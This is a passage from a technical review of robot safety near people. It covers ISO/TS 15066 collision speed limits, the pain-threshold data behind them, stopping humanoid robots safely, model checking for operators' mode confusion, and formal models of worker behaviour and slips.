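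*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for twelve body regions. For the forearm and wrist, the force limit is 160 newtons, the stiffness 40 newtons per millimetre and the mass 2 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues calculate a mass of 5.545 kilograms for the Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, without a tool. The reduced mass μ is therefore 5.545 × 2 / 7.545 = 1.47 kilograms, and √(40,000 × 1.47) is about 242. For a brief blow, the specification doubles the force limit to 320 newtons, so the robot may move at up to 320 / 242 = 1.32 metres per second.

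In this model, the force peaks about 10 milliseconds after first contact. That is too soon for a robot to detect the contact and brake, so it has to be below the speed limit before it hits anyone.

If the forearm is lying on a workbench and cannot recoil, it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass, and μ rises to the robot's full 5.545 kilograms. The contact may also be prolonged, so the cautious choice is the undoubled limit of 160 newtons. The permitted speed drops to 160 / √(40,000 × 5.545) = 0.34 metres per second, about a quarter of the earlier figure.

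ISO's calculation for lasting contact uses the lower force limit but still assumes the arm can recoil, which gives a speed of 0.66 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues warn that this may underestimate the risk. In their model, a trapped forearm hit at that speed would experience a force of about 310 newtons, almost twice the limit.

The formula also leaves out the force from the motors. The die-casting robot that killed an operator in 1984 stalled against his chest and kept pressing. Limiting its impact speed would not have prevented that. A robot that might trap someone also has to detect the contact and stop pushing.

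The same calculation for other body regions, with the same arm, gives these limits:

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Speed limit, brief blow, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed limit, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 140 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

The hand has the highest speed limit when it is free, because it is light and gets knocked aside, but it loses most of that allowance when trapped. The face has the lowest limit, partly because the specification doesn't double the force limit for the face or skull. If a robot can't tell which part of a person it might hit, and the layout doesn't keep heads out of its path, it has to assume that every contact will be with the face. At 0.15 metres per second, the robot takes almost seven seconds to move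 a part one metre.

Factories usually set one constant robot speed based on the worst collision possible at that workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. The robot then moves slowly even when the nearest person is far away. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) finds this drawback in most force-limiting methods.

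Svarny and colleagues combined the two approaches in a mock task in which an operator repeatedly reached into the robot's workspace to replace an object. The robot arm moved at up to 1 metre per second until a camera system detected a body part nearby, then slowed to 0.42 metres per second, a speed at which they allowed contact. It stopped only for the operator's head. This got more work done than the other arrangements they tried, but its safety depends on the camera system recognising a head, and that system was not safety-rated. It tracked only the upper body and ignored detections with a confidence below 0.6 because many of them were false alarms. Raising that threshold reduces needless stops but makes the system miss more people, so a factory would have to measure how often it misses someone before using it.

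### Where the force limits come from

The limits are based mainly on a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe slowly against 29 sites on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which the contact became painful. The limits double for contacts shorter than half a second because other experiments suggested that tissue tolerates brief loads better.

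The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which leaves a margin before injury. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which injury began at about three times the force that caused slight pain. A blow at the limit should be unpleasant for a healthy worker but not injure them.

The specification gives a single value for each body region, although people differ greatly. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, repeated the slow-pressure test at 29 sites on 40 men in their twenties with no chronic illness. Even in this uniform group, pain began at very different forces. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports on impact tests with 37 people. The results differed considerably from those of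 earlier studies because each study had used different contact conditions. The specification describes its values as provisional.

### Children and frail people at home

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the later studies add little data on anyone else. Han's team tested young men, Lucas's team tested 11 men aged 23 to 58, and Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019). Lucas and colleagues note that older people feel pain at lower forces, and that younger women tend to feel it at lower forces than men of the same age.

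The first problem with children is their height. An arm moving at table level may hit an adult on the forearm but a small child in the face. The calculation above permits 1.32 metres per second for an adult's forearm, whereas even the adult limit for the face is 0.15 metres per second.

The formula can also give misleading results for children. A child's forearm is lighter than an adult's, and a lighter body part recoils more easily. If an engineer enters 1 kilogram instead of 2 and changes nothing else, the permitted speed rises from 1.32 to 1.74 metres per second. The engineer would also have to lower the force limit, but these studies don't show by how much.

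The assumption that pain comes before injury is doubtful for frail people. Thin skin can tear and brittle bones can break under loads that would not harm a healthy adult. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes may not feel the contact at all, and Han's team excluded people with diabetes. A push that doesn't hurt can also knock over someone who is unsteady, and a table of force limits does not account for injuries from the fall.

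Keeping a distance is difficult in a home too. If a child runs towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the separation distance required in the first example grows from 1.3 to 2 metres, which is more than the width of many kitchen floors. A robot that helps someone dress can't keep a distance at all, because it has to touch them.

A team building a home robot therefore can't simply cite the table. It could halve the limit for the face as a precaution, but the Panda would then need about 13 seconds to move a cup one metre. Making the arm lighter is more promising. If the robot's mass in the collision formula were 1 kilogram instead of 5.545, the adult limit for the face would rise from 0.15 to 0.26 metres per second. The team would still need medical evidence on how much of that speed a child could tolerate.

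### Disputes about mass and contact area

ISO estimates the robot's mass in a collision as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload. This is easy to calculate, but an arm doesn't have one fixed mass. A person who pushes against the end of an outstretched arm feels more resistance along its length than from the side. The more exact formula is

1 / m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

where u is the direction of the blow, M describes the inertia of the joints in the current pose, and J relates the movement of the joints to that of the contact point.

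Zanella and colleagues compared the two estimates for the Panda over a grid of positions and 20 directions of impact. With ISO's estimate, the average speed limits were between 56% and 90% of those from the exact formula, depending on the body region, so the simple rule usually limits the robot to a lower speed than necessary. In some poses, however, the real mass is larger than ISO's estimate, and the rule then permits a speed that is too high. This error matters more for safety than an overly low limit, but it can't be seen in the averages.

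Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose software that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so that it may move faster, and this worked in their simulations. But the software would have to take effect within the roughly 10 milliseconds before the force peaks, so anyone relying on it would have to verify the sensors, motors and control program as well as the arm's weight.

The contact area is also uncertain. The tabulated forces assume that the robot touches the person over about one square centimetre at most. Zanella and colleagues argue that the permitted force, and therefore the speed, should rise in proportion to the area, so two square centimetres would allow twice the speed.

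The measurements by Lucas and colleagues don't support such a simple rule. The researchers pressed three square probes against six places on the arm. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with a probe 7 millimetres wide and at 64 newtons with one 14 millimetres wide. With the largest probe, which was 24 millimetres wide and had almost three times the area of the medium one, pain began at 32 newtons. The medium probe needed the greatest force in all six places. The exact figures are uncertain because the study tested only 11 men, their results varied widely, and the experimenter used a hand-turned crank. But the study is reason enough not to raise a robot's speed just because someone has fitted a wider pad. The low figure for the smallest probe fits the usual advice to avoid edges and points.

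### Measuring contact on the real installation

The calculation depends on many estimates, so the team also has to measure contact on the finished installation. A tester places a measuring device where the hazard analysis predicts contact, such as the spot on the bench where the arm sets down a part. The device contains a force sensor behind a spring about as stiff as the body part the robot might hit, with a soft pad in place of flesh. Pressure-sensitive film shows whether an edge or a screw head concentrates the force. The robot strikes the device several times while running its actual program at full working speed, with the tool and part it will use in production.

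The tester then compares the highest force in the first half second with the limit for brief contact, and any force after that with the limit for lasting contact. For a forearm, a peak of 250 newtons would pass if the force then fell to 90, but fail if it settled at 180, which is above the limit for lasting contact. The team should decide beforehand whether the doubled limit applies to the first peak when the robot could trap someone. The calculation for the trapped forearm above assumed that it does not.

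A measuring device bolted to the bench can't recoil, so it represents a trapped body part and will overstate the force on a free one. It also measures force only where someone places it. Testers naturally start with the gripper, but the robot arm's elbow may pin a worker against a post.

Lucas and colleagues want to build a dummy that senses pain. They suggest giving it at least two layers of sensors, because numbing the skin changed the force at which their volunteers felt pain with the small and large probes. They also acknowledge that a dummy based on these men would represent only people like them.

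A new tool or payload can invalidate both kinds of check. Adding a 2-kilogram gripper to the Panda barely changes the speed limit for a free forearm, from 1.32 to 1.27 metres per second, but lowers the limit for a trapped one from 0.34 to 0.29. A heavier load can also make the robot take longer to stop. If the robot in the first example takes 0.6 seconds to brake instead of 0.4, the separation distance grows from 1.3 to about 1.7 metres. A metal sheet held by its middle also exposes an edge that wasn't there when the tester measured the empty gripper. The team has to repeat the measurements with the new tool and the most awkward part it will carry.

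### Robots that fall when the power goes

Both approaches assume that the robot can reach a *safe state*, a condition in which it no longer endangers anyone. For a fixed arm, this usually means cutting the power and letting the brakes hold it. Without power, a walking humanoid would fall over, possibly onto someone a body length away, so it has to stay switched on and keep its balance to stand still safely.

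Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined this with a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved a small cube around a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it, a safety controller wirelessly signalled the robot to stop and remain standing.

A humanoid can't always stop at once, because if the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put the foot down first. It may also topple if it brakes too hard. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, but this assumes the usual wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. The system allows 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, and with that delay the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the width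 of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

The team also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced halt within 1.3 seconds every time. These results are encouraging, but a robot that fell in one of every five such stops would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve trials.

Certification is the larger difficulty. In a conventional emergency stop that Siemens uses as a reference, two switches cut the power, and engineers can calculate that the switches will fail dangerously about once or twice in a billion hours. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the G1's balancing software. Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess the light curtain and the controller, but not the robot's own response, so they don't claim that the whole system meets the highest safety levels.

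The American company Agility Robotics gave an earlier version of its humanoid robot Digit an emergency stop that kept the motors powered until the robot had halted without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Those earlier models still had to work behind barriers, but Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Digit 5 watches for people and then moves out of the way, stands still or lowers itself to a seated position. In the company's video, it drops down when someone comes round a corner.

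A robot that lowers itself toward the floor has less far to fall, and if it can rest there without balancing, it can switch off its motors like any other machine. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid maker describes a similar sequence in which the robot recognises that it is facing a person and then powers down parts of itself.

But sitting down takes time. If it took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot was down, and a person coming round a corner may first appear at half that distance. In that case the robot would have to stand still before sitting down. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, and that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels. The earlier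 models worked behind barriers, so those hours are poor evidence of how safely Digit 5 will behave beside people. Before removing the barriers, a warehouse operator needs to know how far away the robot detects a crouching worker, how long it takes to sit with a full load, and how often it falls while sitting down.

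## Checking that the operator knows which mode the robot is in

To check whether a worker might mistake a paused arm for one that is switched off, an engineer has to compare what the robot will do next with what the worker thinks it will do. A computer can make this comparison for simple controls. Measuring contact forces and stopping distances does not reveal this kind of mistake.

### How people lose track of the mode

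*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells an aviation incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. The autopilot had one setting for how the aircraft climbed and another for whether it stopped at a chosen altitude. One captain set it to stop at 5,000 feet. Shortly before that height, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the altitude limit. The only sign that the limit was off was that three letters disappeared from a small window. A tenth of a second after the switch, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the limit was disarmed, the aircraft kept climbing. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet ("Oops, it didn't arm"), and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

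In that incident, the mode changed without a command. A display can also look the same in two modes. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) cites the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The display showed "3.3", but in the active mode this meant 3,300 feet per minute.

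A robot's controls often do different things in different modes, because an arm can move in more directions than a joystick. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes a home robot that people with severe motor impairments control with a mouse cursor and a single button. Clicking a spot on the floor makes the robot look there in one mode and drive there in another. Each of the five modes has its own graphics, and in the looking mode the cursor becomes a pair of eyeballs. Controls that people also use for other things, such as their gaze, are harder to label. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), one participant couldn't tell whether looking at another object cancelled the task.

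Finally, some modes end by themselves, as one did on the forklift that crushed a worker. Protective stops are often meant to end this way.

Bredereke and Lankenau list remedies proposed by Sarter and Woods, who studied airline pilots. Designers should use fewer and simpler modes, and show both the current mode and what could change it. They should also use sound or touch, because the operator's eyes are often busy.

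### Running the robot and the belief side by side

The formal check has four steps:

1. Write the robot as a *state machine*, which is a list of its modes, the events that can happen, and the mode each event leads to. Leave out details that don't affect the mode.
2. Write the operator's belief about the robot as another state machine. It is usually smaller, because people leave out what they don't seem to need.
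3. Feed the same events to both, in every possible order.
4. Whenever the two disagree about something that matters, print the events that led there.

A computer can try every combination if there are finitely many, which makes this a form of model checking.

Rushby applied this method to the autopilot. His model had four climb modes and an altitude limit that was either armed or not. It represented the pilot's belief as a yes or no answer to whether the aircraft would stop at the chosen altitude. The program found the sequence from the simulator in 0.24 seconds: the pilot arms the limit, the aircraft gets close to the altitude, and the pilot selects a climb rate.

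Leveson and Palmer had found the same fault by hand and suggested keeping the limit armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change and reran the search, it found a new conflict. Telling the autopilot to hold its present altitude now disarmed the limit, though the pilot would think it was still armed. He undid that part of the repair, and the next search found that pressing the button again to cancel the limit didn't stop an aircraft that was already levelling off. After he made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, the search covered all seven reachable states and found no conflict.

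Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real autopilot, so these results demonstrate the method but aren't findings about the aircraft. They do show why automating the check helps. Experts had proposed a sensible repair that caused a new problem, and the automated check found the problem in a fraction of a second.

According to Bredereke and Lankenau, Degani and Heymann also model the machine and the user separately, then search the combined model for three kinds of problem state. In an "error" state, the user is wrong about the mode. In a "blocking" state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user's model, and in an "augmenting" state, the user expects a change that the machine cannot make. Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann found an autopilot in service whose display made it impossible for pilots to predict what some of their actions would do.

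### Two kinds of stop, one word on the display

Suppose a robot arm works at a bench, and a scanner watches the floor around it. If someone steps into this zone, the arm makes a protective stop and resumes when the person leaves. A red button triggers an emergency stop, which lasts until somebody presses reset. (On real machines, a reset usually only permits a restart, and someone then has to press start. The example treats them as one action.)

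| State of the arm | Display | What has to happen before it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Working, zone empty | Working | Nothing |
| Protective stop, person in the zone | Stopped | The person leaves |
| Emergency stop, zone empty | Stopped | Someone presses reset |
| Emergency stop, person in the zone | Stopped | Someone presses reset and the person leaves |

A new worker practised only the emergency stop in training. Her belief has two states, "working" and "stopped until somebody presses reset". The requirement to check is:

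always (she believes it needs a reset → it cannot start without a reset)

The shortest path to a conflict has one event. The operator steps into the zone, the arm stops, and the display changes to "Stopped". She now believes that the arm needs a reset, but it will start again as soon as she leaves. She gets no hint of this until the next event, when she steps back off the monitored floor with one hand still stretched over the bench to straighten a part, and the arm moves. Bredereke and Lankenau note that, in general, a user's model can be wrong for several steps before anything surprising happens.

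One repair is to make the display show either "Paused: restarts when you step back" or "Emergency stop: needs reset". If the worker always reads the display, the rerun finds no conflict.

But people don't always read displays. Rushby modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. A milder assumption is enough here. Suppose the worker reads the display whenever the arm starts or stops moving, but may miss a change of message while it stands still. The arm and her belief can now reach seven combinations, one of which is dangerous. It takes three events to get there:

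1. She steps into the zone, and the arm pauses.
2. She presses the emergency stop to be on the safe side.
3. A colleague at the control panel presses reset. Because she is still in the zone, the arm returns to the protective stop.

The operator missed the new message and thinks the emergency stop is still on. If she steps back with her hand over the bench, the arm will start.

The team can fix this by making the arm ignore the reset button while anyone is in the zone. Another rerun then finds six reachable combinations, none of them dangerous. In two of them the operator is still mistaken, because someone else has pressed the emergency stop and she thinks the arm is only paused. When she steps back, the arm stays still, which only wastes time.

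The other repair changes the robot instead of the display, so that every stop lasts until somebody presses reset with the zone empty. The worker's simple belief is then correct, and the check passes even if she never reads the display. But if people enter the zone 60 times per shift and each reset takes ten seconds, the cell loses ten minutes per shift, and the workers have a reason to cover the scanner.

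Both repairs leave one danger that the check can't find. A colleague may press reset while the worker stands outside the zone with her hand over the bench. Both know the mode, so the check finds no conflict. The team has to extend the scanner's coverage to the bench and put the reset button where the whole cell is visible.

The new display, with the extra rule about the reset button, is the better choice for a cell that people mostly walk past. The manual restart is better where people often reach in to adjust parts, even though it takes ten minutes.

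### A wheelchair that steers around obstacles

The early study closest to home use is about Rolland, a powered wheelchair from the University of Bremen. The user drives with a joystick, but software brakes for obstacles or steers around them, then returns the wheelchair to its original heading. The user never selects this avoidance mode, so they can easily miss that it is on.

Bredereke and Lankenau added the user's senses to the comparison by checking what the user could perceive of the wheelchair's behaviour against what the user expected to perceive. To keep the model small, they reduced the range of speed commands to three values (standing still, slow and fast) and included only the nearest obstacle on the wheelchair's path. Even so, one check covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions.

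They found one confusion while writing the model, before running the search. When the wheelchair turns, its back end swings out and may come close to something behind the user's head. The wheelchair then brakes, and the user can't see why.

The search also found two problems that were new to the researchers, although Lankenau knew the wheelchair well. First, the user believed that the steering returned to straight whenever the wheelchair stopped, but the user could set the steering while the wheelchair stood still. This matters because someone who starts to steer only after moving off makes a wider turn and may not get round an obstacle. Second, a user could give a new command before feeling the effect of the previous one. The researchers did not consider this serious at 6 kilometres per hour.

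After the researchers fixed these problems, the search found no further confusion. But two of the fixes changed the model of the user. The researchers corrected his belief about the steering and assumed he knew that he couldn't see behind him. The final proof therefore applies to a better-informed user in a wheelchair that is mostly unchanged. In their recommendations, the researchers say that teaching people about the limits of their senses is unlikely to help much. They also suggest a light that comes on during avoidance, which is the more convincing fix.

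This definition of mode confusion allows a user to be unsure. If she knows only that the wheelchair will react within a certain range of times, any reaction time in that range is consistent with her belief. In the extreme case, someone who believes that a stopped robot may start at any moment is never wrong, whether it starts or not. NIOSH wanted training courses to teach this belief, which protects people who walk past the robot. But a worker who has to reach in and clear a jam needs at least one mode in which she can be sure the robot won't move. A team should check that such a mode exists and that she can recognise it.

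### Where the operator's model comes from

The weakest part of the method is the model of the operator's belief. For the wheelchair, this model came from an interview with one user, Lankenau himself, who had also seen the source code. The researchers acknowledge that this prevented them from finding confusions specific to beginners. Their proof holds only for this user while his beliefs stay the same.

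Manuals and training material are the easiest source for a model of how operators understand the robot, and a model based on them applies to most users. But people forget or simplify what they learned. Rushby suggests starting from the training material, removing the parts that people rarely use, and checking what remains. Training records can help by showing which modes a worker has practised and how long ago.

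Interviews reveal more about individuals, but someone may describe one belief and act on another. Observed errors are better evidence of the beliefs people act on, though an incident log contains only those that have already caused trouble. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a proposal to build the model from questionnaires and refine it into the smallest one that lets a person operate the machine safely, which the team can then teach. According to the survey, extracting an accurate model from a person is still a challenge.

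Rushby answers part of this objection well. He is looking for bad designs, so he doesn't need to know exactly what any particular pilot believes. If a plausible belief leads to a conflict, the design is worth re-examining. This works well for finding faults, but even when a search finds none, people whose beliefs nobody modelled could still run into conflicts.

Some checks don't require modelling the operator's beliefs. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, searched a vehicle system's specification for two kinds of ambiguity. They found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, and 52 that violated at least one requirement on what the interface communicates to the driver. A robotics team could run the same check before interviewing anyone.

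When users' beliefs differ, the team has to run the comparison once for each plausible belief. In the cell with two kinds of stop, an experienced worker sees the protective stop dozens of times a day. She may think "Stopped" always means the arm is waiting for her to leave, so the emergency stop will confuse her. The new worker may take every stop for an emergency stop and be confused by the protective one. Training can't give either of them a definite meaning for "Stopped" that is right for both kinds of stop, so the display has to change.

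Temporary workers may believe that a robot behaves like one they used for another employer. Rushby proposes checking the mental model that suits one aircraft against another aircraft, to find out what pilots need to relearn when they switch. A warehouse could do the same for the two or three makes of robot that its agency staff are most likely to have used. The team should then fix every dangerous conflict, even if only a few workers hold the belief that leads to it.

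### Counting mode errors with real people

Experiments can show which mistaken beliefs people form. In *It's your turn!* (2021), participants in virtual reality worked with an industrial arm that moved some objects and then stopped because it was the person's turn. The arm gave no signal in one version and used a gesture, a light, or both in the others. Depending on the version, 20% to 40% of participants immediately understood that it was their turn in the first round, compared with 70% to 85% in the second.

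Practice evidently helps, but a hospital visitor may only get one round. Some of the others rearranged the objects or waved at the robot to continue, and some tried to move the arm. So people who don't understand why an arm has stopped may well touch it, which is also worrying.

Recent studies of assistive robots measure success, preferences or the number of mode switches more often than mode errors. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) tested a prosthetic hand with eleven participants without a limb difference and one with. Releases succeeded 78% of the time in autonomous mode and 96% in manual mode, while grasping success hardly differed (93% and 95%). The lower release rate in autonomous mode is a reason to let the user decide when to let go, but it is not possible to tell from these figures which failures came from confusion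 and which were technical.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compared ways for a joystick-controlled robot to show its prediction of what the user wants. In each of two tasks, only three of the 25 participants preferred an interface without this feedback. These preferences don't prove that people made fewer mistakes with feedback. But the researchers also recorded the joystick movements and the robot's predictions, so a similar study could count how often people steer against a prediction and measure how long they take to notice that it is wrong.

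Reducing the number of mode switches doesn't necessarily reduce confusion. An assistive arm can guess which movements the user needs next and assign them to the joystick. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) reports a virtual reality experiment in which this significantly reduced mode switches but didn't save time or make the work feel easier. Participants still had to work out what the joystick would do, and the changing assignments confused them. One found it best to "remember where each function was".

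The clearest figures on how the number of modes affects confusion come from driving, because comparable robot data are lacking. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* tested three interfaces for a system that controls a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. With five modes, 31 participants reported being confused, compared with 19 with four modes and two with three. Confusion fell much faster than the number of pairs of modes that people could mix up, which is ten with five modes and three with three. Participants most often mixed up "armed" and "cancelled", probably because the system isn't controlling the car in either mode.

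These counts come from questionnaires, so they leave out anyone who was wrong about the mode and never noticed. Behaviour can also be misleading. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, question how well researchers can measure drivers' awareness of the mode, which researchers often infer from what drivers do. A worker who keeps her hands away from a paused arm may know that it is about to restart, or she may just be busy with something else. A better test would be to interrupt her work at unannounced moments and ask what would make the arm move now. The tester could then compare her answer with the robot's log and with what she was doing.

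Data from homes are the scarcest. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that relatively few robots have been deployed for repeated use at home, and that much of the research took place in laboratories, where failures have minor consequences. A short laboratory session can't show whether someone still remembers all five modes after a month without using two of them.

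### Controllers without a list of modes

The formal check starts with a list of the robot's modes, but a controller that has learned its behaviour from data may not have such a list. In *LAMS* (2025), a language model decides which movements of an assistive arm the user's controls operate. Ten participants switched modes manually less often with it than with the alternatives. The system also adds rules as a person uses it, so it changes somewhat after the team has checked it.

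Control can also shift gradually. *SPIRIT* (2026) shifts authority between the robot and a remote operator according to how uncertain the robot's neural networks are. Fifteen participants rated from 1 to 8 how well they could anticipate the robot's actions and how much a mixed-reality display and vibration or force in the controls helped them follow the shifts. These ratings measure how well people think they understand the robot, so the researchers would still have to compare them with what the robot did to check that understanding.

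Bredereke and Lankenau treat two situations as different modes if the robot may behave differently from then on in a way that matters for safety. This definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so a team can write its own short list of modes without examining the software. For a home robot, the list might distinguish modes by whether the robot can start moving by itself, whether it will let go of what it is holding, and whether it yields when someone pushes it. The team can compare this list with what users expect, but it has to work out the transitions between modes from tests and logs. Checking every path through the resulting model will still miss any behaviour that never occurred in the tests.

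A safer arrangement puts a small conventional program between the learned controller and the motors. This program has a few explicitly programmed modes, such as stopped, slow and normal, and blocks any movement that the current mode doesn't allow. The team can then run the full comparison on these modes, as in the example with two stops. If the blocking works, "stopped until reset" stays true whatever the learned controller commands. In normal mode, the learned controller can still command an unexpected movement, and the comparison of modes won't reveal it.

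## Proving and simulating with a model of the person

Comparing a robot's modes with a worker's beliefs can show that she will misread a stopped arm. Whether she gets hurt also depends on where her hands are when it restarts, so the next checks need a model of what people do. Such models range from those in which a worker may do anything at any moment to those in which she follows a task, makes slips, gets tired and weighs her options. A more detailed model allows more specific predictions, but they apply to fewer people.

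Model checking is the most common way to use these models. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* and found that 130 used model checking, 24 monitored the robot while it ran, and 18 used theorem proving.

### A worker with three states

Suppose a robot arm repeats the same cycle beside a worker, and the model has only three states: her hand is *clear* of the arm's path, she is *reaching* into the path, or the arm has *hit* her hand and the run ends. In each cycle, if she is clear, she can stay clear or reach in. If she is already reaching, she either gets her hand out or is hit.

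The least detailed model lets the person choose freely and gives no reasons or probabilities for her choices. The requirement is that she is never hit, and a model checker immediately finds a violation in which she goes from "clear" to "reaching" to "hit". The team then adds a scanner that stops the arm while a hand is in its path. This removes the step from "reaching" to "hit", and a new search finds no other path to "hit".

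The proof holds however often the worker reaches in, even if she is careless, exhausted or trying to cause an accident. But it depends on the scanner and on the list of things she can do, which doesn't include crawling in below the scanner's beam. A realistic model also needs a limit on how fast people move, because if they could cross the room instantly, the robot could never move safely. The proof doesn't cover anyone who exceeds that limit.

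No real scanner detects every hand. Suppose that it misses one in a hundred and that the arm hits every hand it misses. Suppose also that a worker who is clear has a 10% probability of reaching in during the next cycle. *Probabilistic model checking* adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to a hit. The shortest path takes two cycles and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If she first stays clear for one cycle, the path takes three and has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0009. The probability of a hit within three cycles is therefore 0.0019. The same calculation for 100 cycles gives 8.6%, and other assumptions about the worker change the result considerably:

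| What the worker does when her hand is clear | Probability of a hit within 100 cycles |
|---|---|
| Reaches in with a probability of 10% | 8.6% |
| Reaches in with a probability of 20% | 15.3% |
| Chooses freely in every cycle | At most 39.5% |

For the last row, the model checker finds the most dangerous choices the worker could make. She reaches in on every second cycle, 50 times in all, and the probability that the scanner detects her hand every time is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. This worst-case figure requires an estimate of the scanner's reliability but not of the worker's behavior, which is an advantage because an engineer can test a scanner thousands of times, whereas people's habits vary and change.

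The calculation also assumes that the scanner's misses are independent. If it misses one hand in a hundred because one worker in a hundred wears black gloves, that worker will get hurt the first time she reaches in, and the other 99 never will. The average miss rate is the same, but 8.6% is not the right figure for any of the workers.

Once a model includes positions, speeds and battery charge, there are usually too many paths to add up. *Statistical model checking* instead simulates a random sample of runs and counts how many end badly. In 389 runs with the first worker in the table, about 33 would end in a hit, which puts the chance of a hit at roughly 6% to 12% with 95% confidence. Halving the range takes about four times as many runs. Like a short user trial, 389 runs reveal little about rare events.

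Probabilities for human behaviour are hard to obtain. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, notes that data from phones and cameras may show a person crossing a workspace but not handing an object to a gripper or changing a robot's tool. Askarpour also suggests that probabilistic models could save a company money by letting it leave out an expensive safeguard against a dangerous behaviour if the probability of that behaviour is far below 0.001%. With so little data, leaving it out would be risky, especially for a machine that makes thousands of movements a day.

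### A worker who makes slips

In a more detailed model, the worker carries out a task in a set order of steps, for example fetching a part, fixing it to a pallet and then inspecting it. The modeller then adds typical slips, in which the worker skips a step, repeats it, does it too early or too late, swaps two steps, or does something that belongs to another task.

*Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues, 2017) used slips like these to look for hazards in factories. Its model divides the body into 26 parts, the workplace into regions, and speeds and forces into four levels from none to high. When it is the operator's turn, she can start at once, hesitate or fail to act. She can also stand in the wrong place or do the job badly. The software searches for sequences of events in which the robot could strike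 or trap part of her body and the estimated risk is too high. The team then adds a safeguard, such as a lower speed in that region, and runs the search again.

The researchers chose not to use probabilities, partly because they had no realistic data. They also want a safeguard against every error the safety engineers consider relevant, however unlikely. This seems the better choice for finding hazards, because a guessed probability could hide a serious hazard.

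The same group later analysed a workplace in which two workers and a mobile robot with an arm shared four stations. The researchers divided the floor into 23 regions with three heights each. Searches took about 20 minutes on average and found 60 dangerous situations, 45% of them due to behaviour the designers had not intended. In one, a worker stops the robot to inspect a part but tells it to resume while she is still walking over. She makes this error at step 3, and the arm endangers her head or arms at step 8. In another, she repeats an inspection while the arm is retracting, which could trap her head.

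A separate team of machinery-safety experts assessed the same workplace by hand and found 31 hazards in 40 hours, compared with 60 in 20 hours for the software. These figures overstate the software's advantage, because its 60 situations include repetitions of only 27 distinct hazards, and building a model can take several more days. Most of the difference was in brief blows, of which the software found 44 and the experts 17. The counts for trapping were close, at 16 and 14. An exhaustive search has more to add for blows because they can happen anywhere along the arm's path, whereas trapping happens at identifiable places, such as between the arm and a pallet.

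To keep the search manageable and limit false alarms, the researchers allowed at most four slips in a task of about twenty actions in their experiments with human error. The searches covered 40 or 60 time steps. If such a search finds nothing, a worker who makes up to four of the listed slips faces no unmitigated hazard of the modelled kinds within that time.

People differ from this model most when they invent their own way of doing the job. A worker who tapes over a sensor to save time is following her own version of the task, not making a slip in the official one, and the model may contain none of her later steps. The coarse regions also cause errors. Early searches raised false alarms about positions that the worker and the robot could not actually occupy, and the researchers recommend adding a three-dimensional simulation because the simplification may have made contact detection less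 precise.

### A patient who gets tired

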